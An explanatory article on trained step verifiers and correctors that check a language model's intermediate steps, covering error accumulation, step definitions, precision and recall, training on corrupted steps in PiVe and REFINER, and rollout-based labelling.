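# Trained verifiers that check and correct a language model's steps during generation

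## What a step verifier does

A step verifier is a model trained to check a language model's output as it is being generated. The language model, called the generator, writes a worked solution, a logical formula or a database query one step at a time. The verifier takes in each step, along with the problem and everything written so far, and judges whether the step is correct. Some verifiers, known as correctors, also write a replacement for any step they reject. Researchers build these systems because language models make mistakes partway through long outputs, and those mistakes often make the final result wrong. But verifiers make mistakes too, and a corrector with poor judgement will overwrite correct steps.

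### Why an early mistake matters

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the whole text so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats. If the tokens are grouped into steps y₁ to y_T answering a problem x, the probability of the complete output is a product, which Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use as their starting point:

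P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor after the first is conditioned on the earlier steps. If y₂ contains an arithmetic error, the model computes y₃ from text that includes the error. Plain generation only appends text, so it can't remove the error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins by calculating how errors accumulate over many steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from an error, then all t steps are right with probability pᵗ. The chance of an error-free run falls below one half at step 69 if accuracy per step is 99%, and at step 14 if it is 95%.

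Both assumptions are too simple, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they planted, the more new mistakes the models made, so the errors were not independent. The effect persisted in larger models but largely disappeared in "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

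The other assumption, that models never recover, has aged badly. In 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, could write that such models had no mechanism to correct their own errors. Newer ones often write "wait" and redo a line. When Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases of this kind, they found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. (A phrase is not proof of a successful repair, of course.)

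Jia and Mu (2026) ran a more direct test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the altered step led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, since human annotators put it at 24% on a random sample where the automatic labels gave 44%, but the order of the three did not change. A reasoning-trained model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong final answer in only 16.8% of cases on the hard set.

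A step verifier can help most when the task is hard for the generator. On the easy word problems, Gemma reached the right answer 96% of the time even with a false step in its text, so correcting that step would have changed very little.

It is less clear whether early errors do more harm than late ones. In Jia and Mu's data, alterations spoiled 33.5% of answers when made a quarter of the way through and 22.5% when made three quarters of the way through. But *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that in school mathematics, a wrong number did about equal harm at the second, third and fourth steps, and a wrong operator did more harm late, when the model had less room to recover. The case for checking early is that a lot of later text can depend on an early step, which is true even if early errors are not the most harmful.

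### What counts as a step

*TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of dividing a model's output into steps and finds no consensus among researchers on which to use. In worked mathematics solutions, a step is usually a line or a paragraph. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to put one step on each line. Most work on longer reasoning splits the output at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), and this becomes unreliable when a model uses single line breaks. It can also separate an explanation from the equation it explains, as *StepWiser* (2025) points out, so the verifier has to judge an incomplete piece of reasoning.

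Formal languages have firmer joints. Semantic parsing is the task of translating ordinary language into a formal language that a program can process, and one common target is first-order logic. Its formulas contain predicates, which stand for properties and relations, variables, connectives such as "and" or "if … then", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The sentence "All rabbits have fur" becomes:

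∀x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur))

The formula means that for every x, if x is a rabbit, then x has fur. A predicate's arity is the number of arguments it takes, which is one for Rabbit and two for Have. In the system from *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2024), the first step lists the predicates for a whole passage, and each later step gives the formula for one sentence. Every formula draws on that list, so an error in it is an early mistake in the sense above.

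SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is divided into clauses. SELECT names the columns wanted, FROM and JOIN name the tables and how they connect, and WHERE filters the rows. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, treat each clause as a step. Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPER*, do the same with a stricter definition. They recognise eight types of top-level clause and count anything inside a nested subquery as part of the clause around it. They argue that a whole query is too large a step and a single token too small. Running the whole query shows only that it failed, so a query with one bad join condition scores the same as meaningless text, while a token such as a comma or an alias decides nothing by itself. *Reward-SQL* (2025) instead uses subqueries as steps. The generator writes a chain of them, and a database can run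 each one separately.

Researchers define a wrong step differently, so two verifiers trained under different definitions can disagree about the same step even when both work as intended. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. They counted every later step as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues trained their verifier only on steps up to the first error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, passes a later step that only restates an earlier error but fails one that uses the error to reach a conclusion.

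A step can be correct without being useful. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step that merely restates the problem can earn a high score without advancing the solution.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier may return any of four things:

- A **score** for each step, usually a probability that the step is correct. A verifier of this type is a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to rate a whole solution, so ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60.
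- The **place of the first error**, or a statement that there is none.
- An **explanation**. In what Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call generative models, the verifier writes a critique first and derives its verdict from that.
- A **repaired step**. Thatikonda and colleagues' verifiers, small language models of the T5 family, output either the word "correct" or a rewritten predicate list or formula.

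When a verifier only scores a step, the surrounding program decides what to do with it and can set a strict or lax threshold. A verifier that corrects steps puts its replacement directly into the text, so it has to be right about both whether the step was wrong and what should replace it.

Step verifiers are easy to confuse with three related tools. One is the outcome verifier, which checks only whether a finished answer is right, so it can approve a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In one of Uesato and colleagues' models, trained only to get final answers right, about 20% of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. The distinction can be less clear in practice, because they also found that verifiers trained only on final-answer labels made predictions that agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels.

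A model asked to recheck its own output is not a step verifier in this sense either, because nobody has trained a separate verifier. The model is likely to miss the same kinds of errors that it makes when writing. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found the smallest gains when a model checked itself.

The last relative is a fixed program, such as a parser or a theorem prover. It needs no training and applies its rules identically every time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts the difference neatly: a program's result is "checked rather than predicted", whereas a learned verifier only estimates. Rules can still be too rigid. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the case of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". For semantic parsing the bigger trouble is what a program leaves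 unchecked, and the rabbits show it. Suppose the generator picks the wrong quantifier:

∃x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur))

This means that there is at least one thing that has fur if it is a rabbit. An "if … then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a single thing that is not a rabbit, such as a teapot, makes this one true whether or not any rabbits have fur.

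Yet Prover9, the theorem prover that Thatikonda and colleagues used, accepts both the faulty formula and the correct one. Both are grammatical, and the prover doesn't receive the English sentence, so it can't check either formula against it. If we add the fact that Peter is a rabbit and ask whether Peter has fur, the prover derives "true" from the correct formula. From the faulty one it can derive neither the claim nor its opposite, so it returns "unknown" with no error message. It would have raised an error if the generator had left the quantifier out altogether. Similarly, an SQL query with the wrong join key may run without an error and return the wrong table. A trained verifier receives both the sentence and the formula, so it may catch the mismatch.

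### A short history

Trained verifiers for language models took their present form in work on school mathematics. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems, and trained an outcome verifier to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from a generator 30 times larger. A year later Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on individual steps. Final-answer accuracy was similar, but keeping wrong reasoning out of the solutions required step-level feedback or a verifier that imitated it. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems with 800,000 human step labels (later work mostly generates its labels automatically). Their step verifier, choosing among many solutions, got 78% of a test subset right and clearly beat both an outcome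 verifier and a majority vote. The models and scores are long outdated, but how the verifiers were used is still of interest. All three teams reported their main test results from verifiers that chose among *finished* solutions, and when Uesato and colleagues tried selecting after each step instead, final-answer error rose by one or two points.

### Four verdicts

A step is either right or wrong, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it, which makes four possible verdicts. Here is an invented verifier that checks 1,000 steps, 100 of them wrong:

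| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct | 855 (correct acceptance) | 45 (false alarm) | 900 |
| Step is wrong | 30 (miss) | 70 (correct rejection) | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected steps that were wrong, which is 70 out of 115, or 61%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejected, which is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Overall accuracy is 92.5%, but a verifier that accepted every step would score 90%.

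Precision also depends on the generator. If a better generator makes only 20 wrong steps in 1,000 and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the verifier catches 14 errors and raises 49 false alarms. Its precision drops to 22%, which means that most of the steps it flags are correct.

Here a "positive" is a detected error, but Lu and colleagues and *Variation in Verification* (2025) use the term for a solution judged correct, so their false positive is a miss in the table above. Tests of step verifiers also commonly report an "F1" score. F1 normally combines precision and recall, but in *ScalePRM* (2025) and other work on the same benchmark, it is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on incorrect ones.

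Verifiers can make one kind of error far more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, finds that most model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, but one exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics verifier that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Those figures are for whole responses, and the wrong ones include some with artificial errors. Such a verifier might work very well for picking one good solution out of a hundred, because rejecting correct solutions matters little when plenty remain. A corrector with the same error rates on individual steps would rewrite about two in every five correct steps.

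## Training on deliberately corrupted steps

A corrector needs examples of wrong steps paired with the right replacement, and examples of right steps that it should leave alone. The easiest way to get both is to start from correct outputs and deliberately corrupt some of them. The originals can then serve as the answers for the model to learn.

Take the rabbits again. A dataset pairs the sentence "All rabbits have fur" with its correct formula, and a short program swaps the quantifier. That gives two training examples:

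- Input: the sentence and ∃x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)). Target: ∀x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)).
- Input: the sentence and ∀x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)). Target: "correct".

Let x be the problem, y a correct step and c a corruption drawn from a list. The program computes ỹ = c(y) and pairs (x, ỹ) with a target r that corrects the error. This target can be the whole original step, only the missing part, or a description of the mistake. Training adjusts the verifier to minimize −log p(r | x, ỹ), the usual loss for teaching a language model to produce a given text.

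Researchers often train correctors on artificial errors because the original step serves as the correction for the corrupted one. Human labels like those that Lightman and colleagues collected mark a step as wrong, but somebody would still have to write the replacement. Corruption can also produce many damaged outputs from one correct output.

The recipe assumes that the original is correct and that the corruption makes it wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had trouble with both assumptions when they built a test set of clinical notes with one known error in each. They audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They then tried to delete every trace of a chosen fact from a note, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, mostly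 because the fact was still there in some other form or the note no longer read naturally.

In formal domains, a program can check whether a corrupted step is actually wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built chains of logical deductions with a theorem prover and corrupted one step in each, for instance by altering its conclusion or applying a rule backwards. If the prover could still derive an altered conclusion from the earlier steps, they discarded the example. They also recomputed all the later steps from the corrupted one, because otherwise a model reading the whole chain could find the error by looking for a contradiction between that step and the later ones.

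### PiVe: putting back deleted triples

*PiVe* (Han, Collier and colleagues, 2023) trained one of the simplest correctors of this type. Its generator, ChatGPT, read a short text and listed the facts in it as triples of subject, relation and object, such as ["Francisco Uranga", "occupation", "swimmer"]. The triples form a semantic graph, and ChatGPT often left some out.

For each pair of text and correct graph, Han and colleagues made one training example with the graph intact, whose target was the word "Correct", and another with one triple deleted, whose target was the deleted triple. Most of the deletions were random, but they also targeted triples whose subject and object don't appear in the text, because they had noticed that language models tend to miss these. On KELM-sub, a dataset built from Wikidata, 60,000 pairs gave 110,000 examples rather than 120,000, because graphs with only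 one triple were not used for deletion. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a small model, on these examples.

In use, the verifier reads the text and ChatGPT's graph. If it outputs "Correct", the process stops. If it outputs a triple, the program adds it to the prompt and asks ChatGPT to write the graph again, for up to three rounds. The text about Uranga gave a year of birth and said he represented Argentina at the 1928 Olympics and swam the men's 50 metre freestyle. The verifier first proposed the occupation "swimmer", then the sex "male", and then accepted the graph.

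Han and colleagues also tried a cheaper mode, in which ChatGPT writes the graph once and the verifier's triples go straight into it. They scored both modes by triple F1, which combines the share of generated triples that match the reference graph with the share of reference triples that the generator found. On KELM-sub the scores were:

| | Re-prompting ChatGPT | Verifier edits alone |
|---|---|---|
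| Before correction | 13.50 | 13.50 |
| After round 1 | 17.92 | 17.76 |
| After round 2 | 19.46 | 18.51 |
| After round 3 | 20.17 | 18.55 |

After one round, the two modes perform almost equally well. The verifier alone then stalls, while re-prompting continues to improve the graph. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT fixing other mistakes as it rewrites. In Uranga's graph, for example, it changed the relation "birth year" to "date of birth", matching the reference, without being told to. The extra rounds of re-prompting took about 20 minutes of computing on the test set, compared with 6 for the verifier alone.

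The gains varied widely across datasets. On WebNLG, another collection of texts and graphs, re-prompting raised triple F1 only from 17.29 to 18.57. When the verifier edited the graphs by itself, F1 rose to 18.10, but the graphs were very slightly further from the reference by graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Three human annotators nonetheless preferred the corrected graph in 85 of 105 cases, though the sample included only graphs that PiVe had changed.

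These scores are low partly because a triple counts only if it uses the dataset's own wording. ChatGPT was given just one example of that wording, while the verifier was trained on thousands, so some of the improvement on KELM-sub may come from matching the dataset's wording rather than from catching errors. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large to write the graphs itself, it scored 58.45 on KELM-sub and 54.77 on WebNLG. Anyone who had this training data and wanted only the highest score would have done better to use the fine-tuned model without ChatGPT.

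#### What a verifier learns from deletions

A verifier trained only on graphs with triples deleted can learn to add missing triples but not to remove wrong ones, because its training graphs contain no wrong triples. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a triple whose subject and object are swapped. The mistakes it introduces are also additions. For a text about the song "Mermaid" by the band Train, it added a triple giving the song's instrument as "Singing".

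This limitation probably explains some of the gap between the two modes. In one WebNLG example, ChatGPT had written a faulty version of a triple about a football club's ground, and the verifier proposed the correct version as a missing triple. When prompted again, ChatGPT corrected the faulty one. If the program had instead added the new triple to the graph, both versions would have remained.

Han and colleagues also tried training on three other kinds of corruption. They replaced a triple's subject, relation or object with one from elsewhere in the same graph, and trained a separate verifier to reverse each kind of change. Each verifier then edited the KELM-sub graphs on its own. The one trained on replaced relations raised triple F1 to 15.33, while the other two left it almost unchanged. A score for similarity of meaning fell with every round under all three, although it had risen under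 the verifier trained on deletions. Han and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT rarely makes mistakes about entities, so these verifiers had learned to correct rare errors. Training on deletions worked because ChatGPT's actual mistake was leaving things out.

### REFINER: naming the mistake

Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, trained a verifier that describes the error and leaves the repair to the generator. They call it a critic. It is a T5-based model with 220 million parameters, and they trained a separate one for each of three tasks, with corruptions designed for that task:

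- For **school word problems**, the intermediate step is an equation. A program puts in a wrong number or a wrong operator, or leaves an operator out.
- For **synthetic logic puzzles**, the step is a chain of inference rules. The program makes a rule invalid or drops a link.
- For **short moral stories**, the step is a norm such as "You shouldn't criticize your family's religion". The program reverses the judgement ("It's good to …") or swaps in an unrelated action.

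Because the program introduces the error itself, it can generate the feedback from a template. The feedback has the underlying form ⟨error type, position, hint⟩, where position and hint are optional. If the correct equation is number0 − number1 and the program changes the minus to a plus, the critic's target is "The operator in #0 is incorrect", where #0 is the first equation. For an uncorrupted step, the target is a message that there is nothing to fix.

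The generator has to learn to use such messages. Paul and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training data, so that its attempts were not random. They then had it produce several equations, pick one, receive feedback on it and learn to write the correct equation. During this training, the feedback came from an oracle, a program that compares each attempt with the known answer. The trained critic replaced the oracle only at test time, when it gave one round of feedback.

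On SVAMP, a set of word problems, REFINER raised the share of exactly correct equations from 34.1% to 47.2% with a small generator, and from 46.7% to 53.8% with a larger one. Paul and colleagues also attached the critic to GPT-3.5, which they did not fine-tune. The share of correct final answers rose from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% for Self-Refine, in which the model writes its own feedback. These models are old, and the gains were already smaller for the more capable ones.

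Better steps did not always lead to better answers. On the logic puzzles, the critic raised GPT-3.5's score for correct inference rules from 14.3% to 21.1%, but raised its score for correct conclusions only from 40.6% to 42.1%. GPT-3.5 was evidently reaching many of its conclusions without using the rules it wrote down.

The ablations, in which Paul and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, show where the gains came from. These are for the small generator on SVAMP:

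| Source of feedback | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Oracle in training, nothing at test time | 39.8% |
| Oracle in training, critic trained on GPT-3.5's corruptions at test time | 44.1% |
| Oracle in training, critic trained on rule-based corruptions at test time | 47.2% |
| Oracle in training and at test time | 66.0% |

Of the 13.1-point gain, 5.7 points came from training with feedback and did not require a critic at test time. Using the critic at test time added the other 7.4. An oracle would add a good deal more, though the comparison somewhat favors the oracle because it had three rounds of feedback and the critic had one. Simple rules produced better training data than asking GPT-3.5 to invent mistakes.

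A critic that is wrong too often makes the generator perform worse. Paul and colleagues replaced some of the oracle's feedback at test time with random feedback. The generator already did worse than with the trained critic when a quarter of the feedback was random, and the feedback significantly harmed its results when more than half was random. The generator had been trained with an oracle that was never wrong, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore bad feedback.

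The trained critic's feedback on word problems was exactly right in 69.5% of cases. It failed on equations that contained several mistakes, and sometimes identified only one of them. Even correct feedback could be too vague, because the critic identifies errors without correcting them. When the feedback shows only that an operator is wrong, the generator still has to find the right one. But a false alarm from the critic doesn't by itself overwrite a correct step, as one from a corrector would.

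### Are artificial errors like real ones?

Both systems learned from artificial errors rather than a generator's own. If the artificial errors are easier to spot than real ones, or different in kind, the verifier will do well on a test set made with the same corruptions but poorly in actual use.

Researchers who look for bugs in code met this problem early. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a classifier to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. Their training set contained randomly inserted bugs, with one clean program for each damaged one. The classifier was close to perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the inserted bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%, which meant the classifier missed a large share of the real bugs.

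He and colleagues then added a large amount of clean code, to match the proportions in real software, and precision dropped to 3%. This second drop came from the rarity of bugs, not from what they look like. The table of verdicts above shows the same effect, where a better generator left most of the alarms false. Verifiers trained on artificial errors are prone to this because their developers can choose how many examples to corrupt, and often choose about half. PiVe's training set for KELM-sub had five damaged graphs for every six intact ones. That may have suited ChatGPT, whose graphs very seldom matched the reference, but the same verifier could raise many false alarms with a generator that was usually right.

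Artificial errors aren't always easier to catch, however. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, a process they call tampering. The programmers had access to a critic model and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human reviewer had reported. This is weaker evidence about natural bugs in general than it seems, because the comparison left out those that no reviewer noticed.

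Their critic, CriticGPT, reviewed whole answers and not single steps, but its training tests the recipe well. Versions trained without any tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The likely reason, according to McAleese and colleagues, is that people judging critiques agree with each other more when they know of a definite bug that a good critique should mention. So artificial errors improved performance on real ones. They also shaped what the critic looked for. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Making the bugs harder had not made them representative. (Nor was the tampering free, since people did it by hand.)

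A gap can also appear when the verifier was never trained on corruptions. Fox and colleagues prompted general language models to find faults in clinical notes and measured how often a model scored a flawed note below its clean version, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.939 for errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 for errors curated by physicians. Since the models had not been trained on the constructed errors, the difference suggests that such errors are easier to detect. The alarm thresholds they set on their benchmark did not carry over to real notes either.

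In the same experiments, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on facts that had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on facts that had been removed, and a removed fact leaves no text to point at. PiVe used deletion, which may be a crude corruption, to train a verifier for a type of error that untrained verifiers are particularly bad at finding.

How an error comes about also seems to matter. In *BugPilot* (2025), researchers asked a coding agent, a language model that edits software by itself, to put bugs into working programs. The paper reports that these deliberate bugs lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real ones. Bugs that the agent caused by accident while adding a new feature were harder for all three models in the test.

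Chi and Wang's results are harder to interpret. Their process reward model, trained on corrupted logical deductions, helped pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems. With Llama-3.1-8B as generator, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, its F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 19.2, which is still very low. Both the subject and the source of the errors differed from those in training, so the low score can't be attributed to artificial errors alone. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of mistakes that language models make.

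### Copying the errors that models make

Researchers can make the corruptions more realistic by collecting a generator's real mistakes, sorting them into types and writing a program that imitates each type about as often as it really occurs. Han and colleagues did a little of this by deleting the triples that language models tend to miss, and Thatikonda and colleagues trained their logic verifiers on a longer list of corruptions.

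Others start from a classification of errors. Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *LM²*, trained a verifier on correct mathematical solutions into which they had introduced errors. The verifier assigns each solution to one of nine classes, including conceptual mistakes, computational mistakes and "no mistake", and explains its choice. GPT-4 wrote the explanations for the training data and was given the correct solution when doing so. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, modelled the misconception behind a wrong answer. Their method generates wrong answers that are consistent with an inferred misconception, and these came closer to the wrong options that experts write for multiple-choice tests. They studied students' mistakes, though, and language models may go wrong for other reasons.

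Another approach trains a second model to produce the errors instead of using a catalogue. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" rewrites correct reasoning steps as incorrect ones. It earns a reward when the critic misses the error, and the critic earns one when it catches it, so each gets harder to beat. To exclude harmless changes, a rewritten step counts as an error only if it also makes a language model less likely to solve the problem. This approach addresses the problem of errors that are too easy to catch, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the errors a generator would make by itself. McAleese and colleagues' bugs passed a similar test and still differed from natural ones.

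Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested training on a catalogue of error types under conditions about as favourable as possible. They used four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku, where a program can check every step. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes of fine-tuned models, wrote an error injector with six types of mistake, such as a forgotten carry or one wrong digit, and tuned how often each type appeared. They then collected 100 real multiplication errors from each of three small models and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each real one. For every model, at least 95% of the real errors had an exact match among the artificial ones.

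Next, Wu and colleagues trained the models to correct themselves. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four artificial errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. Training skipped the wrong steps so that the models would not learn to produce them. To test the models, they cut solutions off right after the first error and let the model continue. The error was either artificial or a real one from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

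In multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83% of artificial errors but only 20% of real ones, even though the injector had covered 99% of its real errors. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of artificial errors and 8% of real ones. Qwen did best in multiplication, where it recognised 78% of real errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. When a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it nearly always repeated the same wrong step. Final accuracy in multiplication rose by less than five points.

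Wu and colleagues do not explain how a model could miss an error it had practically seen in training, but they describe real errors as dependent on context, which suggests an explanation. The injector used a catalogue of what real errors looked like, but it chose their positions at random. At most of those positions the model's own calculation would give the right digit, so a wrong one stands out. Real errors occur where the model's calculation goes wrong, and if the model calculates again it is likely to get the same wrong digit.

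If that is right, the result is mainly a problem for models that check themselves, since a separate verifier may calculate correctly where the generator doesn't. A verifier closely related to its generator could still miss many of the same errors. Either way, even if the corrupted steps cover most of a generator's real errors, that doesn't show that a verifier will catch them. The only reliable test is on errors the generator made itself, and *PiVe* and *REFINER* both at least measured their final results on real outputs.

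A model can also be trained on artificial errors first and real ones second. He et al. trained their bug detector on 147,409 functions with an inserted bug and as many clean ones, and then on 626 real bugs alongside 118,888 clean functions. The detector did worse when they left out either stage or mixed the two. Deductive Beam Search, a method for step-by-step reasoning, also trains its verifier on artificial errors before real ones.

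## Training on errors the generator really makes

Real errors are easy to collect by running a generator on enough problems, but harder to find in its solutions. A program that inserts errors can record which steps it changed, whereas a generator's own errors are unlabeled. A person or an automatic method therefore has to decide which steps are wrong, and the verifier learns from any mistakes in those labels too.

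### Human marks and gold answers

For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also moved the solution forward. All other steps were negative. The annotators saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. For about 95% of the labels, the annotators stopped at the first negative step. This kept the work manageable, since checking whether a solution is correct already involves looking for its first mistake.

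Because human annotation is expensive, Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for annotators that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current verifier. Each of these had to contain an error that the verifier had missed. In a simulation where a large verifier replaced the annotators, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random. It also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers. Only 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

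A gold answer takes much less work to obtain. A program can compare it with the final answer of any solution, but this labels only the solution as a whole, not its steps. With a worked reference solution, a program can also compare the steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested two such rules against human marks on school word problems. One accepted a step if a language model judged that it agreed with a step in the reference, and the other accepted a step if its number matched one in the reference. At best, the rules agreed with the human marks about 75% of the time. A solution that takes a different route can contain correct steps that are not in the reference.

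Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use the final answer alone to infer which steps are correct. They mark every step true or false and compute the probability a language model assigns to the marks and the correct answer together. A search program flips one mark at a time and tends to keep the flips that raise this probability. On logic puzzles with planted errors, 91–96% of the resulting marks were right, compared with 69% at best when they simply prompted the same models to judge the steps. On school word problems, only 61–75% of the marks were right. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict the marks without the answer, since a verifier won't have the answer in use.

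### Rollout labels

Wang and colleagues' own method, now a common one, labels a step by what happens after it. A program cuts the solution off after the step and has a language model, the completer, finish it K times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

y = (number of continuations with the right answer) / K

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation gets there and 0 if none does.

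Suppose a generator is asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together. Its first step is "Eight people can sit at a round table in 7! = 5,040 ways." Of ten continuations from this step, three reach the right answer, 3,600, and seven subtract the wrong number of forbidden seatings. So the step gets a soft label of 0.3, even though it is correct.

In an easier problem, finding the total price of two $12 books and a $3 pen, the generator writes "The books cost 2 × 12 = 26 dollars." Six of ten continuations correct the error and finish with $27, so the label is 0.6. This wrong step scores twice as high as the earlier correct step. Hard labels would mark both steps as correct, and a cut-off at 0.5 would misclassify both.

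A rollout label estimates how likely this completer is to succeed from this point, so it depends on the problem's difficulty and the completer's skill as well as on the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict eventual success. A prediction of success may be the right measure for choosing which of several partial solutions to continue, but it is a poor guide for correcting steps. A corrector that rewrote every step scoring below 0.5 would replace the correct first step of the seating problem.

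To check the accuracy of these labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from school word problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with 86% of the marks. Using more continuations made the hard labels worse, because a wrong step is labelled correct if even one continuation happens to reach the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, repeated the comparison on the harder problems in PRM800K with seven different completers, and accuracy was only 61–67%. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters produced more accurate labels (66.5%) than a general model with 32 billion (63.1%).

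Xie and colleagues blame much of this on completers that correct themselves, as in the book problem. They had a second language model read each successful continuation, and counted the continuation as a failure if it had succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question. With one completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to as much as 71%. To address the opposite mistake, correct steps labelled as bad, they trained the verifier, replaced any label that differed from its score by more than a set amount with that score, and trained it again. This helped in their tests, though it could easily entrench the verifier's mistakes. On ProcessBench, the test of finding first errors, F1 was 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after both.

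Another remedy is to account for the problem's difficulty. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels each step by comparing its success rate with that of the previous step, so a low rate on a hard problem doesn't count against a step that left the rate unchanged. A first step has no previous step to compare with and must reach a success rate of 0.5, so this rule would still reject the 7! in the seating problem. Human reviewers checked 450 labels and changed 46, or about 10%.

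Steps from which only one or two continuations succeed are harder to handle. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that when such steps have positive labels, they act like mislabelled errors and harm training. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successes required for a positive label from one in eight to seven in eight, the verifier got worse as the cut-off rose. The two results are compatible if a strict cut-off also labels many correct steps on hard problems as errors. Leaving the doubtful steps out of training may be better than labelling them wrong.

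Rollouts also take a lot of computing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SAPO* that 10,000 problems, with ten solutions of eight steps each, need 800,000 rollouts. They guess that the first error is at the step where the current verifier's score drops most, and run rollouts only from that step and the one before it. This cut computing by a factor of two to three compared with labelling every step.

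### Judgement by a stronger model

A stronger language model can also read the solution and mark the steps directly. In *VersaPRM* (2025), the labelling model receives the question, the right answer, a reference explanation and the solution, and returns the number of the earliest bad step. Its instructions define "bad" to include steps that are hard to verify because they are poorly explained, and steps that lead to a dead end. A verifier trained on these labels will therefore reject some true steps.

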